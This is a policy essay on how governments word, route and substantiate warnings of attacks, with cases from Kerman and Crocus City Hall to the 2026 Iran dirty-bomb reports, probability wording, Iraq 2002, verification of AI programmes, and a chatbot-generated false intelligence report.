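These studies are about threats, but some of their results should apply to warnings. Ministers can overlook a warning as easily as a threat, so a private message from a senior official may get more attention than another press statement. A sender's actions should also matter more than its words, as they did with Zelensky in 2021.

Audience costs work differently for warnings, because the sender does not control whether the attack happens. Suppose a government gains 5 if others believe its public warning and loses 10 if no attack follows. It will publish only if it is more than 50% sure the attack will come, so publication is some evidence of its confidence.

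Now suppose publishing a warning would make half of all would-be attackers call off their plans. A government that is 80% sure an attack is planned should then expect one only 40% of the time. It would lose 6 on average by looking foolish, more than it would gain, so it would keep quiet unless it cared enough about preventing the war to accept the embarrassment.

Kurizaki's point about room to back down applies most directly to a warning given to the attacker. It can also apply to the target, which may find it harder to hold back once its citizens know an attack is coming.

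### The duty to warn

The United States has a rule that can require it to warn even its rivals. *Duty to Warn*, a July 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, applies when an American agency has "credible and specific" information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must then warn the intended victims, American or not, or whoever is responsible for protecting them.

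One senior officer checks that the information is good enough for a useful warning, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty. The second officer may waive it if a warning would unduly endanger sources, if the intended victim appears to be a terrorist or a direct supporter of terrorists, or if the victim is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. If officials are unsure whether the information is good enough and have no grounds for a waiver, they should give the warning. Because of the exception for armed conflict, the rule suits a plot to bomb civilians much better than a planned attack on an army. It does not cover sabotage that would damage a rival's computers without endangering anyone.

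A rule like this can make a warning more believable, because the recipient has less reason to wonder why the sender is warning it now. But officials can still decide when to waive the rule, and a rival cannot see how often they have withheld a warning.

### Kerman, January 2024

On 3 January 2024, suicide bombers attacked a memorial ceremony in Kerman, Iran, for Qassem Soleimani, a general the United States had killed four years earlier. *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack* (Bertrand, 2024) reports that at least 84 people died. The jihadist group Islamic State claimed responsibility.

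An American official told Bertrand that Washington had privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat inside its borders. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) dates the message to more than a week before the bombing. American officials also told *The Wall Street Journal* that the message was early enough, and specific enough about the location, to help Iran prevent the attack or at least reduce deaths. Nobody has published the message, and these officials had an interest in showing that their government had done its duty. It is unclear how the message reached Tehran, since the two countries have no formal diplomatic relations.

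Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel for the bombing. After news of the warning came out, the state news agency quoted a diplomatic source denying it, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Denies Report Of U.S. Tip-Off Ahead of Deadly Islamic State Attack*. A security source told the agency that "even if" the report was true, Washington had only been trying to protect itself from Iran's response.

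Tehran had long claimed that the United States had ties to Islamic State. Anyone who believes this may see an accurate warning as further proof, because it shows that Washington knew what the bombers were planning. A more detailed warning could make the suspicion worse.

Iran's security services may still have acted on the message. Iran International, which is critical of the government, suggests that the warning could explain why Soleimani's family and senior officials were absent from the ceremony, but it offers no direct evidence.

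### Crocus City Hall, March 2024

Two months later the United States warned Russia privately and publicly. American officials told Russia that Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, was a potential target, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal. Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure* dates the private message to 6 March, the day before the American embassy issued a public alert. The embassy told Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow for the next 48 hours.

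On 7 March the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had eliminated an Islamic State cell south-west of Moscow. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *FSB says it prevented 100 Ukrainian terror attacks in past 2 years* (2024) reports that its members were allegedly planning to attack Moscow synagogues. The Kyiv Post links the operation to the American information. The FSB acted so quickly that it may already have been watching the cell, but the timing at least suggests it took the threat seriously.

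The 48 hours passed without an attack. Putin then called the public warnings "blatant blackmail" intended to destabilise Russia, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024) recounts. On 22 March gunmen stormed the concert hall and killed 144 people.

Russian officials said the American information was too general to use, and American officials responded by revealing that they had named the hall. Accounts of the security there conflict. The Kyiv Post relays a Russian YouTuber's claim that guards had orders to carry out stricter checks, while the Kyiv Independent's *US warned Russia that Crocus City Hall was potential attack target* reports no increase in security.

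The warning named the right place but got the timing wrong. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* relays a *New York Times* report that the private message, like the public one, suggested an attack within days. Russia could have guarded one hall heavily for a weekend, but doing so for more than two weeks would have been harder, especially once the warning looked like a false alarm.

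The embassy wrote its alert for Americans in Moscow, but the alert came about a week before a Russian presidential election, and Putin treated it as an attempt to frighten Russians. Katagiri and Min describe this problem of mixed audiences. Putin's complaint was about the public warnings, so it does not show how Russian security officers judged the private warning.

Rivals sometimes use such information. In December 2019 Putin thanked Trump for intelligence that had helped Russia stop a plot in St Petersburg (Iran Times, 2024). Relations were better then, but Putin also had a success to announce, which made it easier to thank a rival. A government that fails to stop an attack has good reason to deny receiving a warning or to call it useless, so the public record probably makes rivals look less willing to listen than they are.

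### The call to Narendra Modi, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then fought with drones, missiles and artillery. On 8 May the American vice president, JD Vance, said the war was "fundamentally none of our business", but the next day he telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi.

American officials told CNN that alarming intelligence had changed their minds, though they did not say what it was. By their account, Vance told Modi that a dramatic escalation was highly probable over the weekend. He urged India to talk directly to Pakistan and described a way out that the Americans thought Pakistan would accept. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and other officials then spent the night on the phone with both countries. Trump announced a ceasefire on 10 May and took credit for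 it.

Modi later told the Indian parliament that when Vance warned him of a large Pakistani attack, he replied that India would respond with a bigger one. His foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who said he was in the room during the call, recalled Vance saying that Pakistan would attack if India did not accept certain things. In India's account, Pakistan attacked that night, India hit back hard, and a Pakistani general then asked his Indian counterpart for a ceasefire. India denies that American mediation produced the ceasefire. Pakistan says its main attack was a response to Indian strikes on its air bases, and it publicly thanked Trump for his help.

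Both governments agree that Vance warned Modi of an escalation, but they disagree about whether the call changed anything. If Jaishankar's account is right, Vance was partly passing on a Pakistani threat, and Modi had reason to discount it, just as the parties in Kydd's model have reason to discount what a mediator says if the mediator mainly wants peace.

Both leaders also had political reasons to tell the story as they did. Trump wanted credit for making peace, and Modi did not want to appear to give in to foreign pressure. The heavy attacks between the call and the ceasefire may have influenced both sides more than anything Vance said. Because the call was private, Modi could accept a ceasefire without appearing to obey Washington. Trump's public claims made that harder, and the Indian government spent months contradicting him.

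### Choosing a recipient

A sender can use several of these routes in turn. It will usually do better to start in private, because it can still go public later but cannot make published information secret again. The main exception is when civilians need to leave or take shelter at once.

| Recipient | Aim | Private or public | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected target | Give it time to prepare | Private first; public if civilians must act | It ignores the warning or strikes first |
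| Ally | Plan aid, sanctions or a joint response | Private; public later if voters need persuading | It leaks the information or disputes the evidence |
| State with influence over the attacker | Have it press the attacker to stop | Private | It passes the information to the attacker |
| Attacker | Show that surprise is lost | Private, to leave room to back down | It finds the leak or attacks sooner |
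| Rival facing a terrorist attack | Save lives | Private, with a separate notice for the sender's own citizens | It suspects the sender's motives or blames it for the attack |
| Public | Help people protect themselves and expose false pretexts | Public | Panic, or lost credibility if no attack comes |

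## How to word the warning

A warning that an enemy is dangerous is of little use to the recipient unless it also specifies an attack to prepare for, such as one on a particular harbour next week. A usable warning has seven parts.

- Event: what does the sender expect, described so precisely that both governments would later agree on whether it had happened?
- Actor: who would do it, and who would have to give the order?
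- Period: between which dates does the sender expect it?
- Likelihood: what is the chance, as a number or a range?
- Evidence: how good is it, and which parts of the claim does it support?
- Disproof: what would the sender expect to see if it were wrong?
- Request: what should the recipient do, and what should it avoid doing?

Precise wording also makes a claim easier to answer. In March 2026 an interviewer asked Grossi, the head of the IAEA, whether Iran had been "days or weeks away from building a bomb". According to the Arms Control Association, he replied "no". If the claim had been only that Iran was a threat, he could not have answered it so briefly.

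### Considering, preparing and being able

On 16 November 2026, nine months into the war between the United States and Iran, seven American officials told CNN that Iran was developing plans to attack senior members of the Trump administration in Washington. According to CNN's *US intel indicates Iran developing plans to potentially detonate a dirty bomb*, the weapon would be either chemical or a dirty bomb, which uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material.

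In *Scary intel drops are their own kind of dirty bomb*, Croucher (2026) finds three claims in this report that most of the public will hear as a single claim. The officials had different evidence for each.

| Claim | What officials told CNN |
|---|---|
| Iran is considering an attack | The plotting was "very specific" and named places and targets, but for now Iran was giving itself options |
| Iran is preparing one | There was no evidence of a decision to go ahead, and officials disagreed about Iranian chatter that bomb materials were already hidden in the United States |
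| Iran is able to carry it out | Its capability had not grown, and whether it had people in place was "a matter of debate" |

Suppose, with invented numbers, there is a 90% chance that Iran is considering an attack, a 10% chance that it would then go ahead, and a 50% chance that it could carry the attack out. The chance of an attack is 4.5%. Someone who hears only that Iran "is planning" an attack may think the chance is closer to 90%. Defence ministries routinely plan for wars they never fight, so a plan alone is weak evidence of a decision. A 4.5% chance could still justify extra guards, and one source called the government's contingency planning "prudent".

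Officials then described the danger in different ways. The White House said in a statement that "at this time there are no credible threats to the homeland" (Backus, *White House says "no credible threat" after Iran dirty bomb report*, 2026). The next day President Trump nodded when a reporter asked whether Iran was planning to detonate a dirty bomb in the capital, and said, "We're looking into it" (Reuters, *Trump says US taking seriously report of possible Iranian dirty bomb plot*, 2026). Rubio did not think there was "any imminent threat" (Hunnicutt and Singh, *Rubio says no imminent threat to Washington*, 2026). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, called Tehran's threats "aspirational" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Trump says he’s ‘looking into’ reports about an Iranian bomb plot*, 2026). By 20 November Trump was speaking of "a rumor" (Israel National News, *Trump warns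 Iran*).

These statements conflict less than they appear to. "Credible" describes the evidence, "imminent" describes the timing, and "aspirational" suggests that Iran wants to do something it cannot yet do. Iran could have had detailed plans without being ready or determined to use them. But the White House's phrase is hard to reconcile with the Secret Service's decision, a week earlier, to move the treasury secretary into military housing because of Iranian threats. A resident of Washington could not have told from any of this how large the danger was.

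The reports also included little about the source of the intelligence. Earlier that month, Israel had warned the United States and Gulf governments that Iran was considering using chemical weapons. Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Israelis gave the Gulf states no supporting evidence. Some American officials took the warning seriously, while others suspected Netanyahu of trying to draw Trump back into major combat. The warning reminded some officials of the 2002 intelligence on Iraq, according to IBTimes UK's *US Officials Fear Netanyahu Chemical Weapons Claim*.

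*Reporting Raises Fresh Questions About Israeli Role*, published by Common Dreams, which opposes the war, quotes a later *New York Times* article. The *Times* reported that Israel had also shared intelligence about an Iranian plot to use chemical agents against senior American officials, while pressing Trump to join a new bombing campaign. CNN had not mentioned Israel. The *Times* did not say who supplied the dirty-bomb claim, so the journalist who concluded that Israel had planted the whole story went further than the evidence. But if the chemical and dirty-bomb plots were the same, CNN's audience needed to know that the information came from a government that wanted air strikes.

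### What "likely" means to different readers

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

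Later surveys have had similar results. In 2018, Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on phrases such as "real possibility", and most answers for that phrase fell between about 20% and 80%. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, describes an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but differed widely on most other expressions.

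David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the probability terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

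American intelligence analysts have an official scale, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203.

| Wording | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

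A scale helps only if readers have it in front of them. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used these terms. Without a guide, the numbers people assigned to the terms matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range was printed in brackets after the words, the figure rose to 66%. Showing the scale in a separate window, or in a note that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase, helped little.

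Even the official ranges can be too wide for a warning. In the earlier example, a government should take precautions once the chance of attack passes 10%. "Very unlikely" could mean 6% or 18%, and only the higher figure would justify precautions. Warnings of war often concern chances of this size, so the sender should give a narrower range of its own when it can.

Many analysts dislike numerical estimates because they suggest more precision than the evidence allows, and some fear that a number will make leaders reckless. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested the second concern in 2017 in experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But people who produced the estimates themselves became more overconfident, especially those who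 were worst at estimating. A sender should therefore check how accurate its analysts' past estimates were before sharing new ones.

Likelihood is also different from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a new foreign leader might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and should expect to change that number as soon as better information arrives. The recipient of a low-confidence estimate therefore knows that it may be worth waiting for more spying. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. It also requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption.

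Politicians apply these grades unevenly. Croucher recalls that a leaked intelligence report questioned whether the American strikes on Iran in 2025 had destroyed their targets. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the report as "preliminary" and "low-confidence", then repeated his own assessment.

### How the caveats disappeared in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the government published a shorter public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major judgments in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported by the reporting behind them. In a few significant cases it also found "layering", in which analysts had built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying over the earlier uncertainty.

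If a conclusion depends on three successive judgments, and each has an 80% chance of being right when the earlier ones are, the conclusion has only a 51% chance of being right. An analyst who treats the first two judgments as settled will put that chance at 80%.

Officials removed more caveats when they prepared the public version. They kept an estimate of the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile but cut the classified text's statement that "we have little specific information" about it. They also cut phrases such as "we judge", which had marked some statements as opinions. On Iraq's nuclear programme, they reported what "most analysts" thought without saying that the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, or why.

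Political leaders went further. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". Investigators later established that Iraq had destroyed almost all its chemical weapons in 1991. In 2008 a majority of the Senate committee found that some senior officials' public statements had gone beyond the intelligence or contradicted it.

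Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, compares Powell with Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador who told the United Nations in October 1962 about Soviet preparations to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Both men presented intelligence as beyond dispute, but only Stevenson was right, so their confident tone did not help listeners tell the sound case from the unsound one.

People who repeat a warning can drop its dates and conditions as easily as its doubts. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iran could have a usable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to pursue the capability", as quoted by The Daily Beast. In February 2026, shortly before the war began, Trump said that Iran would soon have a missile able to hit the United States. Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) found in *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence,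 say sources* that American intelligence reports did not support this.

Senders can make it harder for politicians to exaggerate a warning by putting the condition and the likelihood in the same sentence as the claim, because a speechwriter can easily leave out a caveat that appears two pages later. Agencies should also write the public version themselves and keep their disagreements in it.

### Dates

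Giving a date prompts ministers to act, because without one they can put off preparing for war. It can also damage the sender's reputation if nothing happens that day, as the American government found when it told its allies to expect a Russian attack on 16 February 2022.

The best-known date in the rivalry between the United States and China, 2027, comes from a remark to Congress. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years." Journalists and politicians added six to 2021 and began to treat 2027 as the year China might invade. Davidson was asking Congress for billions of dollars at the time, so he had a reason to make the danger sound close.

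Other officials have tried to explain what the 2027 date means. In June 2021 General Milley told Congress that Xi Jinping wanted his forces to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not amount to an intention to attack. Burns said in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the army to be ready by then but had not necessarily decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. In May 2025 Hegseth repeated the point about capability at a conference in Singapore, but added that the threat "could be imminent", which again blurred the distinction between capability and intention.

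The date prompted the US Navy in 2024 to make readiness for a possible war with China by 2027 one of the main aims of its planning. If 2027 passes quietly, many people will decide that the warning was wrong, even though an army can meet its leader's deadline without ever attacking. Davidson's own words would be hard to disprove, because he did not say what would count as a "manifest" threat. Planners may also relax in 2028, even though a Chinese army that had met the deadline would be as capable as before.

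A sender should say whether a date refers to a capability, a decision or an attack. If it expects an attack but does not know when, it can give the chance for a whole period. Suppose the chance is 3% in each of the next eight weeks, provided no attack has come before. The chance of an attack within the eight weeks is then about 22%, which is high enough to justify many precautions. But a sender that named a single week would have about a 97% chance of being wrong. The sender can also promise an update on a fixed day, so that recipients do not take a quiet week to mean that the warning has expired.

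### An assurance and a defensive option

Because each side's fear can increase the other's, the sender should suggest a safer response than striking first, such as dispersing aircraft or keeping copies of important data. The sender should also offer help if the recipient cannot do this alone.

The suspected attacker also needs a reason to hold back. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, discusses Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener also believes "and if you do I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Such an assurance is worth giving when the other side might otherwise attack because it fears what the sender or its allies will demand later.

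Trump's public reply to the alleged plot in November 2026 contained only a threat. He threatened Iran with "a price the likes of which no country has ever paid before." Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called the report fabricated and accused Washington of laying "media groundwork" for more aggression, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says takes 'very seriously' possible Iran threat to Washington* (2026). One of the American officials who spoke to CNN thought Iran understood the risk of retaliation. But if Iran's leaders believed their regime might not survive, they might decide the risk was worth taking. A bigger threat would then do little to restrain them, but an assurance that the United States would not try to overthrow them might do more, if they could believe it.

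Yoder gives three reasons why good intentions are harder to signal than a willingness to fight.

- Shifts in power: a rising state may behave well only because others can still punish it, so its restraint today says little about what it will do when it is stronger. A rising state's threats, by contrast, become more believable as it grows.
- Vulnerability: many reassuring acts, such as withdrawing troops, expose the state that makes them. Even peaceful states therefore hesitate, and a hostile state that also holds back does not stand out.
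- Unclear motives: when a state gives way on one issue, others cannot tell whether it is generally friendly or does not care about that issue. A state that wants concessions has good reason to be open about what it cares about most.

All three apply in a technology race. The leading side is growing stronger, opening its laboratories could reveal its methods, and a rival may assume that a leader who limits one kind of AI system did not want that system anyway. Yoder thinks reassurance is possible, but his argument suggests that a broad promise of goodwill will achieve little and that a sender should tie its assurance to the move it wants to prevent. The sender should also promise only what it controls. An ally can promise not to join a retaliatory attack, but it needs the target's agreement to promise that the target will not launch one.

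### One warning, written twice

Imagine that on 1 April a government learns that a country called Corvia may sabotage an ally's largest AI data centre. An alarmist official might write to the ally:

> Corvia is planning a devastating attack on your AI programme. It has the capability to destroy everything you have built, and there is a serious possibility that it will strike by June. You must act now, before it is too late.

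A more useful message would be:

> We put the chance that Corvia will try to sabotage your data centre at Lake Orrin by 30 June at 10–20%, and we ask you to take three precautions by Friday. Corvia's military hackers have broken into the network of the power station that supplies the site. We have high confidence in this because we observed the intrusion ourselves. We have no evidence that Corvia's leaders have ordered an attack, and we have low confidence in our information about their intentions because it comes from one source, who heard it second-hand. An attack could probably (55–80%) stop work at the site for several weeks. We would lower our estimate if the hackers left of their own accord, or if we found them in many power stations that have nothing to do with AI. We would raise it if Corvia told its citizens to leave the area. We ask you to shut the hackers out, test your backup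 generators and store a copy of your models elsewhere. We will send engineers and pay half the cost. We also ask you not to attack Corvia's data centres. If you agree, we will tell Corvia privately that we know about the intrusion, and that neither of us will publish it or retaliate if Corvia withdraws. We will write again on 1 May, even if nothing has changed.

The revised warning omits the word "planning" because it merged three claims. The ally now learns that Corvia has gained access to the power station, that it may not have decided to use that access, and that it could probably interrupt the work. The revision also replaces "destroy everything you have built" with a stoppage of several weeks, a loss the ally can weigh against the precautions, and identifies the site in danger.

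A probability range replaces "serious possibility", which Kent's colleagues could have read as anything from 20% to 80%. The estimate still covers the period to the end of June, but with a letter promised for May, a quiet April will not discredit it. Separate confidence levels show the ally that the intrusion is well established and that the judgment of Corvia's intentions is less certain. The list of signs that would change the estimate gives the ally's own spies something to look for.

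The most important change is that the second message asks the ally to take three defensive steps and explicitly asks it not to attack. The original wording, "Act now, before it is too late", is also what an adviser would say in favour of a first strike. The offer to pay half the cost makes the request more believable, and the private assurance lets Corvia withdraw without public embarrassment.

The alarmist version's one advantage is that a busy minister will read it to the end. The useful version therefore puts the likelihood, target, period and request in its first sentence, so that the most important qualification still reaches a minister who reads no further, or a cabinet that hears an aide quote only that sentence.

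## How to make a warning checkable: evidence, inspectors and hotlines

Even a letter as careful as the one about Corvia leaves the ally wondering whether the hackers exist, so the ally will want to see the records of the intrusion. If those records reach Corvia, its hackers will learn how the sender caught them and hide better next time.

A sender can put rough numbers on the choice between persuading the recipient and protecting its source. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 60% chance of coming, and that easy precautions would avert a loss of 50. A summary of the evidence has a 30% chance of persuading the recipient, and the intercepted message itself has a 70% chance. Showing the message instead of the summary is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 50, or 12. If showing it would lose a source whose future warnings are worth more than 12, the sender should keep the message back. But because the recipient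 gets the benefit and the sender loses the source, a sender that cares half as much about the recipient's losses as about its own will show the message only if the source is worth less than 6. Even an honest sender will therefore often show too little.

Sometimes a sender can hide its source by sharing a second copy of the evidence, obtained another way. British codebreakers first read Zimmermann's telegram of 1917 on a cable that also carried American diplomatic messages, and they did not want Washington to know they were monitoring it. A British agent then obtained the copy that had gone on to Mexico by commercial telegraph. Britain gave the Americans that copy, and the Germans concluded that the leak was in Mexico.

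### The photographs of October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites in Cuba. Eleven days later, at the United Nations Security Council, Adlai Stevenson asked the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, whether the missiles were there. Zorin refused to answer, and Stevenson then showed the council enlarged photographs on easels.

Stevenson did not mention Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who had been spying for Britain and the United States. Penkovsky had supplied missile manuals that helped American analysts identify what the U-2 had photographed and estimate how soon the missiles would be ready. Harrington points out that Moscow already knew about the U-2 and its abilities, which probably made the photographs easier to release. Revealing the manuals could have led Soviet investigators to Penkovsky. The KGB had already arrested him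 on 22 October, three days before Stevenson spoke, and the Soviet Union executed him the following May.

Believing the photographs took some trust too. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that the first ones seemed to him to show a field cleared for a farm, and that he had to take the analysts' word for the rest. The claim was also unusually easy to check with photographs, because a missile site is large and doesn't move, but no photograph could have shown whether Khrushchev meant to fire the missiles.

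### From assertion to inspection

A sender's word alone is the weakest support it can offer for a warning. It exposes no source, but it persuades only a recipient that already trusts the sender. Dean Acheson, who took the Cuban photographs to Paris, recalled that President de Gaulle accepted Kennedy's account before looking at them. In 2021, French officials no longer trusted Washington enough to take its word.

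A summary adds details that the recipient can compare with its own information, but it may reveal more than the sender intends. In April 1986 President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin about a nightclub bombing. He did not release the messages, but the Libyans could work out from his description that the Americans were reading them, and they reportedly changed their codes.

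Raw material is more persuasive if the sender has not cut it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the American ambassador played the Security Council a recording of the pilot's radio messages. Days later the State Department corrected its transcript to include the pilot's remark that he was firing cannon bursts. The correction gave some support to the Soviet claim that he had fired warning shots. Even a recipient that can hear the tape should ask what the sender has left out.

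Commercial satellite pictures let a recipient check a claim without relying on the sender, and they don't expose a spy. By 2022, Harrington writes, companies such as Maxar and Planet were photographing Russian forces almost continuously. But even clear pictures of the build-up left room for doubt about Putin's intentions.

Outsiders can also use such pictures to challenge a warning. In August 1990, American officials warned Saudi Arabia that the Iraqi forces in Kuwait might attack it next. The following January, Florida's *St. Petersburg Times* reported that specialists had examined Soviet commercial pictures from mid-September and found no sign of the huge force the Pentagon had described. The pictures were taken too late to show whether Iraq had threatened the border in August, and the Pentagon did not publish its own.

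Inspection by a trusted outsider is the strongest option. An inspector can go where satellites cannot see, and because the inspection gathers new evidence, the sender can keep its own source secret. But the accused state has to let the inspector in, and the recipient has to be willing to act on the result. In 1967 Egypt's own general found no Israeli build-up, but Egypt kept moving its army.

### The India–Pakistan crisis of 1990

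In 1990 American officers did this kind of checking on both sides of the border between India and Pakistan. An uprising against Indian rule had begun in Kashmir, which both countries claim, and India accused Pakistan of arming the rebels. Pakistan had recently held its largest ever military exercise. In February, Indian tank units that had been training in Rajasthan, near the border, stayed there instead of going home, and Pakistani officers feared an attack that would cut their country in two. In April the Indian prime minister, V. P. Singh, told Indians to prepare psychologically for war.

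Washington feared escalation more than a planned attack. India might strike rebel camps on the Pakistani side, Pakistan might start to lose the war that followed, and its leaders might then turn to nuclear weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and American intelligence believed Pakistan could assemble one, though neither government admitted to having a bomb.

President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser. On 20 May Gates told Pakistan's president and army chief that Pakistan lost the war in every American simulation, that it should expect no American help, and that it should stop supporting the rebels. The next day he went to New Delhi and urged restraint. He also proposed steps to build confidence, and reportedly offered American intelligence to confirm that both armies had pulled back.

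That spring, before he arrived, military attachés from the American embassies in both capitals had begun travelling to the border areas with their hosts' permission. They reported that neither army was in position to attack, and American diplomats used the reports to calm each government. An officer on the ground can notice what a satellite may miss, such as whether tank crews have drawn ammunition or soldiers are still going on leave. India soon withdrew its tanks from Rajasthan, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to tell each other about large exercises in advance.

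People still disagree about how close India and Pakistan came to war in 1990. In 1993 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that Pakistan had armed aircraft with nuclear weapons. Richard Kerr, who had been deputy director of the CIA during the crisis, told him it was more frightening than the Cuban missile crisis. The next year, at a meeting organised by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, American diplomats and attachés who had served in the two countries disputed Hersh's account, saying they knew of no credible evidence that Pakistan had deployed nuclear weapons.

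The attachés' evidence is strong on tank and troop movements, which they went to see. It is much weaker on nuclear weapons, because nobody let them look for bombs under the wings of Pakistani aircraft. Kerr may have seen intelligence that they had not. The effect of Gates's mission is uncertain, since tension may have been easing before he landed. But the attachés did give two nervous governments reason to believe they had time.

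### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Arms inspectors prefer things they can measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a Soviet missile, the SS-20, that looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to understand the inner workings of models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

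It is easier to estimate how many chips a data centre can run than to tell what the chips are doing. Satellite photographs of its cooling equipment and power lines help analysts make that estimate. If a site can draw 100 megawatts, and each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking, the site can run at most about 70,000 chips.

| Question about the rival | What outsiders can check | What they may miss |
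|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does it have? | Buildings, power supplies and chip sales | Smuggled chips and computers it rents abroad |
| What are the computers doing? | Changes in power use, and the developer's records if it shares them | Whether a job is research or ordinary business |
| What can its newest model do? | Test results, if the developer gives access | A better model that it keeps back, or abilities the testers fail to bring out |
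| Does it intend to attack? | Published doctrine and military exercises | A decision by a few leaders |
| Will it deploy a system this week? | Very little | An order to start software on machines that are already running |

An analyst who counted only the data centres on Chinese soil would miss the computing power that Chinese customers can rent overseas, which is a serious gap. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), new American restrictions in November cover overseas data centres where they can do so.

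Private companies lead AI development, and AI changes quickly. Fujimoto and Benz warn that the technology may have moved on by the time diplomats finish negotiating. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. The recipient of a warning can check a claim such as "they have connected a data centre of this size to the grid" more easily than a judgment such as "they are about to overtake us".

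### Forged evidence and false trails

Eighteen months before his success at the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, Stevenson showed the UN a photograph of an aircraft with Cuban air force markings and said that defectors had flown it in an attack on Cuban airfields. The CIA had painted the markings to hide its own part in the attack, and nobody had told Stevenson. A sincere messenger can present forged evidence, so the recipient of a warning needs to ask who made the evidence as well as who is presenting it.

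Giving outside experts the original document can expose a forgery. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When the IAEA received documents about a supposed sale by Niger, its experts soon found they were fakes. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. A summary would have concealed that mistake. AI tools now make it easier to fake a voice or photograph. A digital signature only partly solves the problem, because it can show who issued a file but not whether the contents are true.

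False evidence can also arise without a forger. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an alarm that spring, during the war with Iran, over a report, circulated across the American military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarises how the mistake happened.

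1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military made plans for an armed boarding, and aircraft took off.

The standard format probably made the mistake harder to catch, because officers who might have questioned a chatbot's guess received what looked like finished intelligence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the episode could have led to human extinction, which goes well beyond the evidence. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded without going to war.

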